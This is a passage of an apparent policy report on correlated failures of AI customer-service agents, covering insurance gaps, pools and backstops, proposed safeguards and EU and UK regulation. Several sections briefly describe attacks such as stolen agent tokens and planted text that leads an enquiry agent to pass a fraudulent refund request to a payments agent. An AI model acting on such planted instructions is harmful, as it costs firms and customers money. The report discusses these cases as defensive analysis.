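The opposite mistake is also possible. If the shared failure had only a 0.1% chance a year, it would fall outside the worst-year-in-200 test. An insurer could then sell the policies cheaply, pass the test and still be unable to pay if the failure happened.

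Insurers normally pass large risks to reinsurers, which insure the insurers. This works for storms and earthquakes because heavy losses in Florida don't necessarily coincide with heavy losses in Japan. But hotels in both places may use the same AI model, and a fault in it could cause losses in both at once, so spreading policies around the world reduces the risk less.

Real policies lie between the two extremes. Trout and colleagues point out that each developer sells several kinds of models with different weaknesses, and they believe that most companies that build on models keep a backup from another developer. Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest less protection, since those teams used second models mainly for purposes other than backup.

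To price the risk of a shared failure properly, an insurer has to know which of its customers use the same model, and the customers may not know either. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey, described by CSIS, found that insurers collected little data on how their customers used AI. An insurer may therefore believe it holds 1,000 separate risks when it holds something closer to one.

### What insurers have excluded, and what they now sell

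Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" policies. These policies do not mention AI, so firms assume that AI is covered.

When an insurance policy doesn't explicitly address a risk, a firm can learn only after a claim that its insurers need not defend it. For example, CSIS reports that in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of claims about social-media addiction, though that case did not concern agents.

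Since 2025, insurers have moved to exclude AI explicitly. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 US insurers have applied to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a hotel might lose cover for a claim because a guest wrongly blamed an AI agent.

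An insurer may ask to exclude AI without reducing anyone's cover. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so. Law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, quoted by CSIS, argue that worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because insurers are already paying some claims under existing policies.

In 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon gave the Financial Times the main reason for insurers' caution. He said insurers can pay for one firm's mistake, but not for an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". In the worked example, one firm's mistake leads to a $1 million claim and the provider's mistake to a $1 billion one.

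The exclusions can also leave gaps between policies. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing cyber, professional, directors' and employment cover independently, so a firm may have no single policy that protects it fully. Suppose a supplier's update makes a hotel's agent cancel 50 rooms. The loss could be uninsured, because the hotel's cyber policy might require a break-in, its professional policy might exclude AI, and its general policy might cover injured guests but not lost bookings.

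Even when a policy covers AI, there can be a dispute over how many events a failure counts as. Suppose a supplier has cover of $5 million per event, and one faulty update costs 400 hotels $100,000 each. If the losses count as one event, the supplier's insurer pays $5 million. If each hotel's loss counts separately and the policy has no yearly limit, the insurer pays $40 million. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies define what links such losses into one event. They note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

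Insurers now sell new cover for AI, but mostly in small amounts. Armilla AI sells policies of up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy with the customer and pays if the AI falls below it. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Aon's research describes changes in policy wording and selective products, not a broad new class of insurance, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*.

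Some of this cover excludes failures that many firms would share. CSIS reports that AXA XL's AI extension covers companies that develop or run their own models, but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for AIUC, recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at model developers for now. The exclusion keeps ordinary cover affordable, but it leaves hotels to bear the shared losses. It also brings back the problem of attribution, because the insurer must show that the model, rather than the hotel's instructions, was at fault.

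Firms also cannot count on the developers to pay. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, less than a third of the $1 billion in the example.

### Pools, loss data and a public backstop

A mutual pool, in which members insure each other and own the insurer, works badly if they all depend on the same supplier. Suppose 400 hotels each pay $10,000 into a pool, which then holds $4 million. If they share one supplier and a fault there costs each hotel $100,000, the pool can cover only a tenth of the $40 million loss. If ten suppliers serve 40 hotels each, a fault at one costs $4 million, which the pool has just enough to cover. This assumes that the ten suppliers do not all use the same model.

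Trout and colleagues instead propose a mutual insurer for the leading model developers. Its members would cover each other's largest losses, pay for shared safety research and check each other's practices. US nuclear power companies already have such an insurer. An AI mutual would have very few members, each with a large share of the total risk, and some depend on each other for computing, as Anthropic does on SpaceX. But its members would at least know enough to judge one another, unlike those of a pool of hotels.

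Sharing loss data would help insurers tell common failures from rare ones. The Closed Claims Project pooled insurers' malpractice claims from anaesthesia and used them to improve safety. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply. They propose a shared database of AI incidents that records the model, the product version, the cause and the estimated loss. An insurer could use it to see, for example, that 300 small refund errors came from one version of a model.

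A database does not make losses independent or provide money to pay for them. Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that AI changes so fast that last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's. Insurers may be slow to contribute because good data give them an advantage over competitors. The law scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who think that cyber insurers did little to improve their customers' security, therefore want regulators to require the collection of standardised incident data.

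A public backstop would pay for losses too large for insurers and the industry. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act, which covers accidents at US nuclear power plants. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs losses beyond that. The CrowdStrike outage cost large US companies an estimated $5.4 billion. Under the same limits, insurers would pay $0.5 billion of a loss that size, the industry would pay $4.9 billion, and the government would pay nothing. For most failures in customer service, the arrangements among companies would therefore matter more than the public guarantee.

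CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop but introduce it in stages, after work to collect loss data has begun. Without that data, Congress would have to guess how much the industry should pay before the government steps in. CSIS's funder, Fathom, promotes a related proposal to license independent organisations that check AI systems, but the case for collecting data first does not depend on it.

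A government backstop can change firms' behaviour even if it never pays out. CSIS says that a backstop would cost nothing if nobody ever needed it, but that counts only the payouts. If firms expect the government to cover the largest shared failures, they have less reason to pay for a supplier that uses a different model. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US guarantee for terrorism insurance has encouraged this kind of carelessness. A large industry layer reduces the danger because companies pay before the government does.

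The law would also have to define which events trigger payment. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, a day before a hearing at New Jersey's highest court. After an AI failure, an official might have to decide whether 10,000 losses at hotels, banks and shops came from one fault in a model or from 10,000 separate mistakes.

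## Which safeguards have been proposed, and which failures would each one stop?

Compensation and insurance matter only after something has gone wrong. Other measures can prevent a failure or keep it small, but no single firm can take all of them. For example, a hotel can make its own agent ask a guest before it cancels a room, but it cannot make the airline's agent explain what "approved" means or stop a developer from sending every hotel a faulty update on the same day.

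### Why control moves out of one firm's reach

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three governance tiers, according to the common rules that bind any two agents that interact.

In the lowest tier, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an airline whose booking agent passes refunds to the airline's payments agent can change the instructions of both, read all their logs and switch them off together. A firm and its agent supplier also belong here, because they jointly run one agent. In practice, the supplier controls some things the firm doesn't, such as when the agent is updated.

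In the middle tier, several organisations connect their agents under rules they negotiate themselves or accept from a platform. The airline and the hotel would be in this tier if their shared customer system set terms for messages between clients' agents. Neither firm could switch off the other's agent, but the platform could reject a badly formed message or suspend a client. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because two national regulators follow one international framework.

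An open environment has no such rules. A hotel that receives a message from a stranger's personal assistant may not know whose assistant it is, who built it or even whether it is software, and the hotel controls only its own response.

A firm can change tiers without noticing. Suppose a hotel designs its agent for human guests. If a guest who has logged in and accepted the hotel's terms sends an AI assistant instead, the hotel has moved to the middle tier. If an anonymous visitor sends one, the hotel is in an open environment. The lowest tier's safeguards still help, but they no longer cover everything that can go wrong.

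### What the firm that runs the agent can do

Narrow permissions limit the damage when someone steals the agent's token or misleads the agent with planted text. A hotel's agent, for example, needs to open the booking of the guest who is writing and change its dates, but it doesn't need to download the guest list. A token without export permission would have blocked the bulk exports in the Salesloft Drift theft, though the thief could still have read records one by one.

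A daily limit on how many records an agent can retrieve slows down a thief who has stolen its token. If a hotel's agent handles 50 cases a day, a limit of 200 records leaves plenty of room for its normal work. A thief who kept the token for ten days would get at most 2,000 records from a hotel that may hold half a million.

Short-lived tokens help when a token leaks by itself, for instance in a support message, because one that expires after an hour is useless the next day. They help little if the thief also takes the refresh token that produces new ones, or stays inside the supplier's systems. Both measures mainly require setup work, but they also stop the agent when a guest needs something nobody foresaw, and staff must then take over.

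Permissions can go out of date while an agent is working. Reid and colleagues describe a procurement agent that is allowed to spend up to $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. Checking permission again at each important action would prevent this.

The same check blocks attacks that go through a second agent. An attacker might plant a refund request with a hotel's enquiry agent, which cannot issue refunds but can pass the request to a payments agent that can. If the payments agent accepts every request from other agents, limiting the enquiry agent's permissions does not prevent the refund.

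Required fields stop an agent from passing on an incomplete case. In the example of the contractor's trip to Sydney, the chatbot would send the booking agent a form instead of a sentence. The fields for departure airport and cabin class would be empty, so the booking agent would ask for both before buying a ticket. The best evidence comes from Barrak's multiple-choice tests, where structured hand-offs brought one chain of agents back up to the accuracy of its first agent working alone. The gain in customer service could be quite different.

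Someone has to decide which facts each task needs, and a person has to handle cases that fit no form. A completed form can still cause mistakes, because an agent may fill an empty field with a guess, or two firms may read the same entry differently, as the airline and the hotel did with "approved". Reid and colleagues suggest that agents also log how they interpreted what they received. The hotel could have used an entry such as "refund approved, so the trip is off" to find where the mistake began, though the entry would not have saved the passenger's room.

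An agent can ask the customer to confirm before it takes an action that the firm cannot undo. In the flight example, asking the passenger whether to cancel the room would have prevented the loss. Asking takes little effort, but an answer may take hours, and it has to come from the passenger. If the passenger's own assistant misreads the airline's email and replies instead, the hotel will receive a confident but wrong confirmation that it should cancel the room.

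Staff can confirm large or unusual actions, but people who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them. Reid and colleagues propose limiting each reviewer's load and slowing the system down when requests exceed that limit. They also propose planting known errors among the requests. If a supervisor plants 50 bad refunds and staff catch 30, the firm learns that they miss about 40% of such errors.

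Rollback means saving the state of a task so that the firm can return to it. This works well inside one firm, for example when an agent has put the wrong dates on 300 bookings. But a hotel that restored yesterday's copy of its whole database would lose every correct booking made since then, so it needs a way to reverse individual actions. The hotel also cannot take back a room that another guest already occupies.

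### Backup staff and backup models

When several model providers fail on the same morning, as in September 2026, a firm may have only its staff to fall back on. In the earlier outage example, raising staff capacity from 3,600 to 4,500 contacts an hour cut the time needed to clear the queue by about two-thirds. If one person handles six contacts an hour, the increase requires 150 more people on duty across the sector. They can do other work between outages, as long as that work can wait when an outage occurs.

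A firm can test this fallback by switching its agent off for an hour and checking whether staff can find the bookings, have permission to change them and remember the rules. A test in a quiet hour will not show how staff would cope with a storm, so the firm also has to estimate the queue that would form in one. Reid and colleagues suggest always reserving some decisions for people to keep their skills from fading.

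A second model can also keep the service running if it has spare capacity and does not depend on the same data centre. It is less useful for checking the first model's work. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when similar models fail together, their agreement looks like confirmation. It advises firms to treat unanimous agreement on an ambiguous case as a possible warning, and to add checks that work differently, such as fixed rules or human review. A rule that the hotel's agent may cancel a room only at the guest's request would have caught the mistake over "approved", whichever model the agent used.

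If both models lack the same data, only more data will help, and the proof by Cohen and colleagues indicates how much. In the earlier example of an identity document that one person in 10,000 carries, cutting the chance that the data misses it from 37% to 1% takes about 46,000 examples instead of 10,000, and each further tenfold cut takes another 23,000. A hotel cannot collect those examples for its supplier, but it can have a person check unfamiliar documents.

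A firm that adds a second model also has to maintain a second set of prompts and tests. If the second model checks every case, the firm pays to run both models each time.

### Putting one agent in charge

Checks can fail because no agent has the job of reviewing the whole result. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies in their experiment with teams of Claude agents, which caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent. In one remedy, the manager made one of the eight programmers a safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work.

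On average across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by about 26 percentage points with the safety lead, 15 with the specification, and 32 with both. Using both was also the most reliable option. The lead alone gave uneven results with two of the models, and the specification alone helped inconsistently.

A group chat helped somewhat with the more capable models, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Reviews by other agents did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close it either.

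The two successful remedies seem to work differently. With a safety lead, teams more often tested the finished program, found the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. The specification hardly changed how often teams did these things, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents' separate decisions more cautious. The task set safety against cost, so catching more patients also meant paying for more treatment.

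In the news-recommender task, the combination brought teams with every model except Opus 4.6 close to the single agent. In a third set of tasks, where teams wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1's teams above the single agent's.

An airline could apply this by assigning one agent to check, before a case closes, that the passenger has a seat, a room and the right refund. Nobody has tested that in customer service. The agent would have no authority over the hotel's bookings, so it could report a missing room but not restore it.

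### What suppliers and shared systems can do

A supplier can send an update to a few clients before the rest. In the earlier example of an update that tripled the error rate at 400 hotels, the supplier could have started with 20 of them. Those 20 hotels handle 1,000 cases a day between them, so their daily mistakes would have risen from about 20 to 60, far outside the usual variation. Withdrawing the update after one day would have limited the harm to about 40 extra mistakes, compared with 800 if all the hotels had received it.

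This assumes that the supplier learns of mistakes on the same day. A guest may discover a wrongly cancelled room only on arrival, so each stage has to last longer than customers take to complain. Rare faults can also go unnoticed in the early stages. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 would appear about once every ten days at the first 20 hotels, but twice a day after all the hotels had the update.

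Staged updates are common for other software, and CrowdStrike promised to adopt them for the kind of update that caused its 2024 outage. Their main drawback is delay, which is dangerous when the update fixes a security flaw that attackers already know about.

A shared customer system can limit how many requests it accepts, but refusing a request has to take little work. In the earlier booking-system example, each refusal took a tenth as much work as a completed request, and retries kept the system down after a three-minute stop. If a simple gate in front of the system cut that to a hundredth, the system could recover from a 24-minute stop. Genuine customers would still have to wait, and an airline with many cancelled flights would reach its limit just when its passengers most need help.

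A circuit breaker slows or stops activity when some measure passes a limit. Whoever runs it needs to see the total across firms, because a fault that adds two mistakes a day at each hotel may not trip any single hotel's limit. Reid and colleagues propose graduated responses, from slower service to a complete pause. They would hide the exact limits so that agents cannot stay just below them. Hiding the limits also makes it harder for depositors' agents to rush to withdraw money just before a pause, though a pause that everyone expects could still start a run.

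Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers, but the signals for triggering one are less clear in customer service. A storm and a faulty update can both triple room cancellations within an hour, and a breaker that counts only cancellations would stop the agents in both cases. Pausing every hotel's agents for three hours would also leave staff with the same queue as a three-hour outage. A breaker that blocks only cancellations and refunds, while agents keep answering questions, would do much less harm.

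Delays before a transaction takes effect give people time to notice a mistake, and they slow the feedback between agents. Locking in some depositors' money had this effect in Fu and colleagues' simulated bank runs. A delay must last until the relevant check is finished. In the flight example, the airline's reviewer rejected the refund the next morning, so holding the room for an hour would not have saved the booking. Holding the room overnight would have, but the hotel would then lose a night's income whenever a cancellation was genuine. The hotel could reduce that cost by holding only rooms whose guests had not confirmed the cancellation.

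Suppliers can also disclose which models, cloud regions and backups their agents depend on. A hotel that uses Grok as a backup for Claude needs to know that both may run in Memphis, so they could fail together. Reid and colleagues note that a firm cannot see or influence which models other firms' agents use unless their shared agreement requires disclosure.

Disclosure does not stop any failure by itself, and a list goes out of date whenever a developer moves work between sites. The list also shows attackers which targets are most valuable. Firms may respond by all moving to the supplier that looks safest, which would create a new concentration.

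### What only groups of firms can do

A common vocabulary would remove the confusion over "approved". The airline, the hotel and the card issuer could replace the word with separate terms for refunds awaiting review, refunds the airline has authorised and refunds it has paid. They would have to agree on the terms, change their software and keep the definitions current. Even then, an agent might choose the wrong term.

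Reid and colleagues therefore propose that both agents also state the terms as they understand them before a transaction. The hotel's agent would reply that it was about to cancel the room because the guest was no longer travelling. The airline's records would show that the passenger was on the morning flight, so its software could stop the exchange without anyone noticing that the two firms used a word differently. This adds one message per transaction, and it fails if the airline's agent accepts the reply without checking it.

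In joint tests, firms look for failures that no firm can find by testing on its own. They connect their agents in a copy of the real system and introduce faults, such as late replies, contradictory records or incomplete messages. They then check whether the agents keep the fault from spreading, pass it on or recover from it. The same set-up could show whether a backup model has enough capacity when many firms switch to it at once.

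Such tests can cover only a small part of what might happen. If ten firms each run one of three versions of an agent, there are 59,049 combinations, and every update adds more. A firm without testing partners can simulate other firms' agents, but the result depends on its guesses about how those agents behave. Test results also go out of date. A booking agent that works well alongside a handful of others may face dozens of new competitors six months later.

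Joinable logs help after a failure. Each firm would record its agents' actions under a shared case number and add a digital signature, which reveals any later change. An investigator could then compare the three records of "approved" and see where the meanings diverged. A signature commits the firm to its record but does not prove that the record is true. Firms also have reasons to limit what they share, because the logs would hold customers' data and possible evidence against the firms themselves.

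Sharing incident reports can protect firms that a fault has not yet reached. After the Klue theft, for example, a direct report from the first victim might have let other clients cut their connections sooner.

Reid and colleagues list three public collections of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. These mostly record harm that has already become public. The smaller failures that firms discover internally would be more useful for prevention, but firms seldom report them because they fear for their reputations. Firms can share information without exposing customers' records. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The trial did not cover agents' mistakes, but hotels could use the same method to compare unusual cancellations.

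### Who sent this agent?

Most of these joint measures require firms to know which agent they are dealing with. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, separates an agent's identity from its authority. Knowing which software sent a request does not show whether it may make that request. For example, a hotel asked to cancel a booking mainly needs proof that the guest has allowed this agent to cancel it. The proof may have to distinguish between running copies of the same software, and to cover any agents that the software creates to do part of the job.

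Requiring agents to prove their authority would stop a stranger's agent from cancelling a guest's room. It would not have prevented the original mistake, because the airline's agent was genuine. It also would not help when planted text misleads an agent that has permission to act.

Identifying agents also creates a privacy risk. If hotels, airlines and clinics can all recognise the same person's agent, they could combine what they know about that person. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent must find a flight that suits a medical condition and leaves time for a job interview, without their current employer finding out. No single company needs all of those facts.

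In an open environment, a firm can limit its agent to a few harmless actions and treat every incoming message as untrusted, or it can rely on voluntary standards to identify the agents it deals with. The first option is available now, but the agent can then do less for honest customers.

The second option works only if one person can't easily create many identities. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents per person. If a hotel allows each agent ten requests an hour, a person with 88 agents can make 880. A limit per booking or payment card would be harder to evade.

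Cancelling an identity is also difficult because, without a central authority, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which suits a single purchase better than an assistant that runs for months. There is also no one who can halt a failure across many platforms. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the operators together to arrange a halt, and that the legal position of an operator who ordered one is unclear.

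### What was in use by December 2026

Payment networks have gone furthest in putting their proposed safeguards into use. Visa and Mastercard launched their systems in October 2025. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Mastercard's would register and authenticate agents before any transaction, while Visa's would help merchants identify agents that intended to buy. Mastercard's Agent Pay began working in Australia in January 2026 for Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards. The shop, its bank and the card issuer can each see that an agent made the purchase.

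By late October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). That figure does not measure purchases. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that merchants and payment processors are still preparing for agents that pay with substitute card numbers.

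Methods for proving what the customer approved are less settled. Existing payment systems assume that a person is making the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this problem, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has a similar aim. According to AAIF, an industry foundation for agent standards, an agent can use the two to prove what a user approved, but the credential it pays with still depends on the card network. No open standard covers that credential across networks.

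Even a complete payment standard would prevent only some customer service failures. It could stop an agent from buying a ticket the customer never approved, but not from cancelling a room the customer wanted to keep.

Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, compared public figures on software downloads and development as of 19 November and found that the most publicized specifications were often not the most widely used. Developers have largely settled on two standards for connecting agents, A2A for messages between agents and MCP for access to tools, but many schemes for identity and delegation still compete.

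Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth had the most downloads among the identity schemes, though downloads are a rough measure of use because developers may try software without deploying it. It lets an agent sign its requests, so a website can recognise the agent instead of blocking it as an unknown bot. It does not show whom the agent acts for or what that person has authorised. Edwards runs two companies in this field and has an interest in the gap that Web Bot Auth leaves.

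Other schemes are still proposals. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes a plan by GLEIF, the foundation that manages a global system of company identifiers, to link agents to the organisations that sent them. When internet engineers met in San Francisco in November, they were still debating how to identify agents and trace delegated tasks.

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that firms will hesitate over high-stakes transactions until agents have verifiable identities, defined limits and authority that people can withdraw. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards and would gain influence from such a system.

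Certification is harder to assess. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the insurer AIUC, requires a log of each step an agent takes. Reid and colleagues cite it for several safeguards but give no figures for how many firms comply. They also stress that individually safe agents can fail as a group, so certificates for the airline's agent and the hotel's would not show that the two work safely together.

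In the table, "strong" means that real incidents or long use elsewhere support the safeguard, "moderate" means that experiments or close parallels support it, and "weak" means that the support is mainly argument.

| Safeguard | Failure addressed | Who acts | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and short-lived tokens | Stolen tokens, planted instructions | Firm and customer system | Strong for theft, weak for planted text |
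| Required fields in hand-offs | Missing context | Firm | Moderate |
| Confirmation and rollback | Mistaken cancellations and payments | Firm | Weak |
| Tested human fallback | Outages | Firm | Moderate |
| Second model | Outages, errors by one model | Firm | Moderate for outages, weak for shared errors |
| Safety lead with a written specification | Problems that no agent in a team checks | Firm | Moderate, but only for other tasks |
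| Staged updates | Faulty new versions | Supplier or developer | Strong for other software |
| Rate limits | Surges and retries | Customer system | Moderate |
| Circuit breakers and delays | Runs, feedback, mass errors | Platform or bank | Moderate in finance, weak elsewhere |
| Disclosure of dependencies | Hidden common causes | Supplier | Weak |
| Common vocabulary and joint tests | Mismatched meanings, group failures | Groups of firms | Weak |
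| Joinable logs and incident reports | Repeated faults, unclear attribution | Groups of firms | Weak |
| Agent identity and proof of authority | Impersonation, unapproved purchases | Payment networks and standards bodies | Weak, though some schemes are in use |

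## What do regulators already require, and what do the rules miss?

Most of these safeguards are voluntary. The strictest binding rules cover developers of the most capable AI models in the EU, and suppliers that many banks depend on. A company that sells agents to hotels may fall outside both groups.

### The AI Act's category of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" to define a category of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. To fall into this category, a model must have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The risk must be specific to those capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale from the developer to the firms that build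 on the model.

This presumption does not depend on how many firms would stop working if the model failed. Suppose one developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model for ten research institutes. Another uses 5 × 10²⁴ to train a model that answers guests at 50,000 hotels. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities only in the first model.

Reach does matter when the Commission designates a model on its own initiative. An annex to the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But this threshold counts a firm that tried the model once the same as a firm whose agent uses it to handle every booking. Hacker and colleagues also argue that the annex is still tied to the idea of the most advanced models.

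Which harms qualify depends on how the word "specific" is read, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. Under the first, the type of harm must be unique to the most advanced models, so almost nothing qualifies, because older models can cause the same types of harm. Under the second, the level of risk must be significantly higher in advanced models, so some harms qualify. Under the third, advanced models need only have the relevant ability, even if other models have it too, so many harms qualify. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third reading but conclude that the law supports the second.

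A refund agent's ordinary mistakes would usually fail that test, since weaker models tend to make more of them. Correlated errors might pass it, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. The chance that many firms fail the same customer could therefore grow with capability. That argument is untested, and its evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

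The code of practice that accompanies the Act focuses on four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, including discrimination and invented answers, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that these will get much attention in practice. They also point out that a model could lose its systemic-risk status when newer ones overtake it, even if its users and risks stay the same. This matters for customer service because many firms deliberately keep their agents on an older version.

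### What the Commission could do about a faulty agent

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict the sale of a model or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

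Suppose a developer's new version makes the agents at 400 hotels cancel rooms by mistake. The Commission could ask for the developer's test results and examine the new version. It could fine the developer only for a breach, such as a missing safety evaluation, and a rise in wrong cancellations is not by itself a breach. These powers would be of little use if the fault lay in the agent supplier's software or in the hotels' shared customer system.

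The developer might not have to report a night of lost bookings, because it does not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights.

Using the power to withdraw a model could also cause a shared failure, as the US export controls did in June. Europe has a precedent in data protection law. Reed and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over its use of personal data. The AI Act does not require firms to register ordinary service agents, so the Commission would not know beforehand which firms' customer service a withdrawal would stop.

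The Act places heavier duties on firms that use AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring. These firms must follow the developer's instructions, provide competent human oversight, check the input data, keep logs, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. These duties would help protect against bad updates and missing records. But Hacker and colleagues note that most chatbots are not high-risk. An agent that rebooks flights, for example, mainly has to disclose that it is an AI.

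### Agents on very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, ties its duties more closely to reach. The strictest apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess four groups of risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and harm to public health, minors and victims of gender-based violence.

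Hacker and colleagues prefer the Digital Services Act's approach to the AI Act's because it does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced technology or require an effect on the market. They also point out that the Digital Services Act deals with harm that spreads among a platform's users, while the AI Act deals with harm that spreads from a model into the products firms build on it.

Basing duties on size leads to odd results for customer service. A very large booking site must assess the risk of discrimination if it adds an agent that turns away people with unfamiliar names, but a hotel with the same agent on its own website does not have to. This law doesn't require either of them to assess what would happen if the agent stopped working for a day.

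When a developer's model is part of a very large platform, the AI Act presumes that the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act also satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless the assessment leaves out a significant risk. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the assessment covers how the AI and the platform change each other's risks, and which risks arise only from combining them. They want both laws to address collective harms explicitly, and they would extend the AI Act's definition of systemic risk beyond the most advanced models and effects on the EU market. These changes would make it easier to treat many firms' exclusion of the same customers as a systemic risk, but they would not give regulators a count of the firms using each model.

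### How finance oversees shared suppliers

Financial regulators base their rules on how much firms depend on technology rather than on how capable the technology is. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services, test their systems and report major incidents. Firms must file the first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The most important firms must also have testers attack their live systems at least once every three years.

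The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) combine these registers to identify critical suppliers, assessing how many firms rely on each supplier for critical work and how hard it would be to replace. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first designations on 18 November 2025. A lead overseer can now inspect each designated supplier and recommend changes.

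In the UK, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", usually on a financial regulator's recommendation. A company under consideration has three months to respond, and the Treasury then decides within another three, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. Once a company is designated, the Bank of England and two other regulators can gather information, assess the company's resilience, and make and enforce rules for its critical services, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

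The rules require the supplier to manage changes to its software, map what its services depend on, control risks from its own suppliers and test how it would respond to a severe disruption. It must also communicate openly with regulators and clients during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

These duties address several of the failures described in earlier sections. Controls on software changes could catch a faulty update before it reached 400 firms. A dependency map could show that two models run in Memphis, and a duty to inform clients might have given Klue's customers an earlier and clearer warning. But the rules apply only to designated companies, and only to the services they provide to financial firms. Banks also remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for a supplier's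 failure.

### Which AI companies are on the lists?

Neither list includes a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU's first list has 19 suppliers, mostly large cloud and platform companies, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The UK named the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in July 2026, along with Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Salesforce, whose customer system was the target of the Drift and Gainsight thefts, is not on the UK list.

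Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply AI models or agents, but UK oversight covers only specific services that the Treasury considers systemic. When a bank uses a model through one of their clouds, regulators may therefore oversee the cloud computing but not how the model's developer tests a new version.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By mid-November, the Treasury had designated cloud providers but not AI developers. The law does not limit the number of designations, though the government expects the number to stay small.

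Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that matter most to UK financial firms. The figure does not show how many of those systems share a developer.

Regulators have a reasonable case for waiting to designate suppliers of AI agents. Designation is meant for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and a bank can still make payments if its chatbot stops. The case weakens if agents start to approve transfers or if the bank no longer has the staff to do the agents' work.

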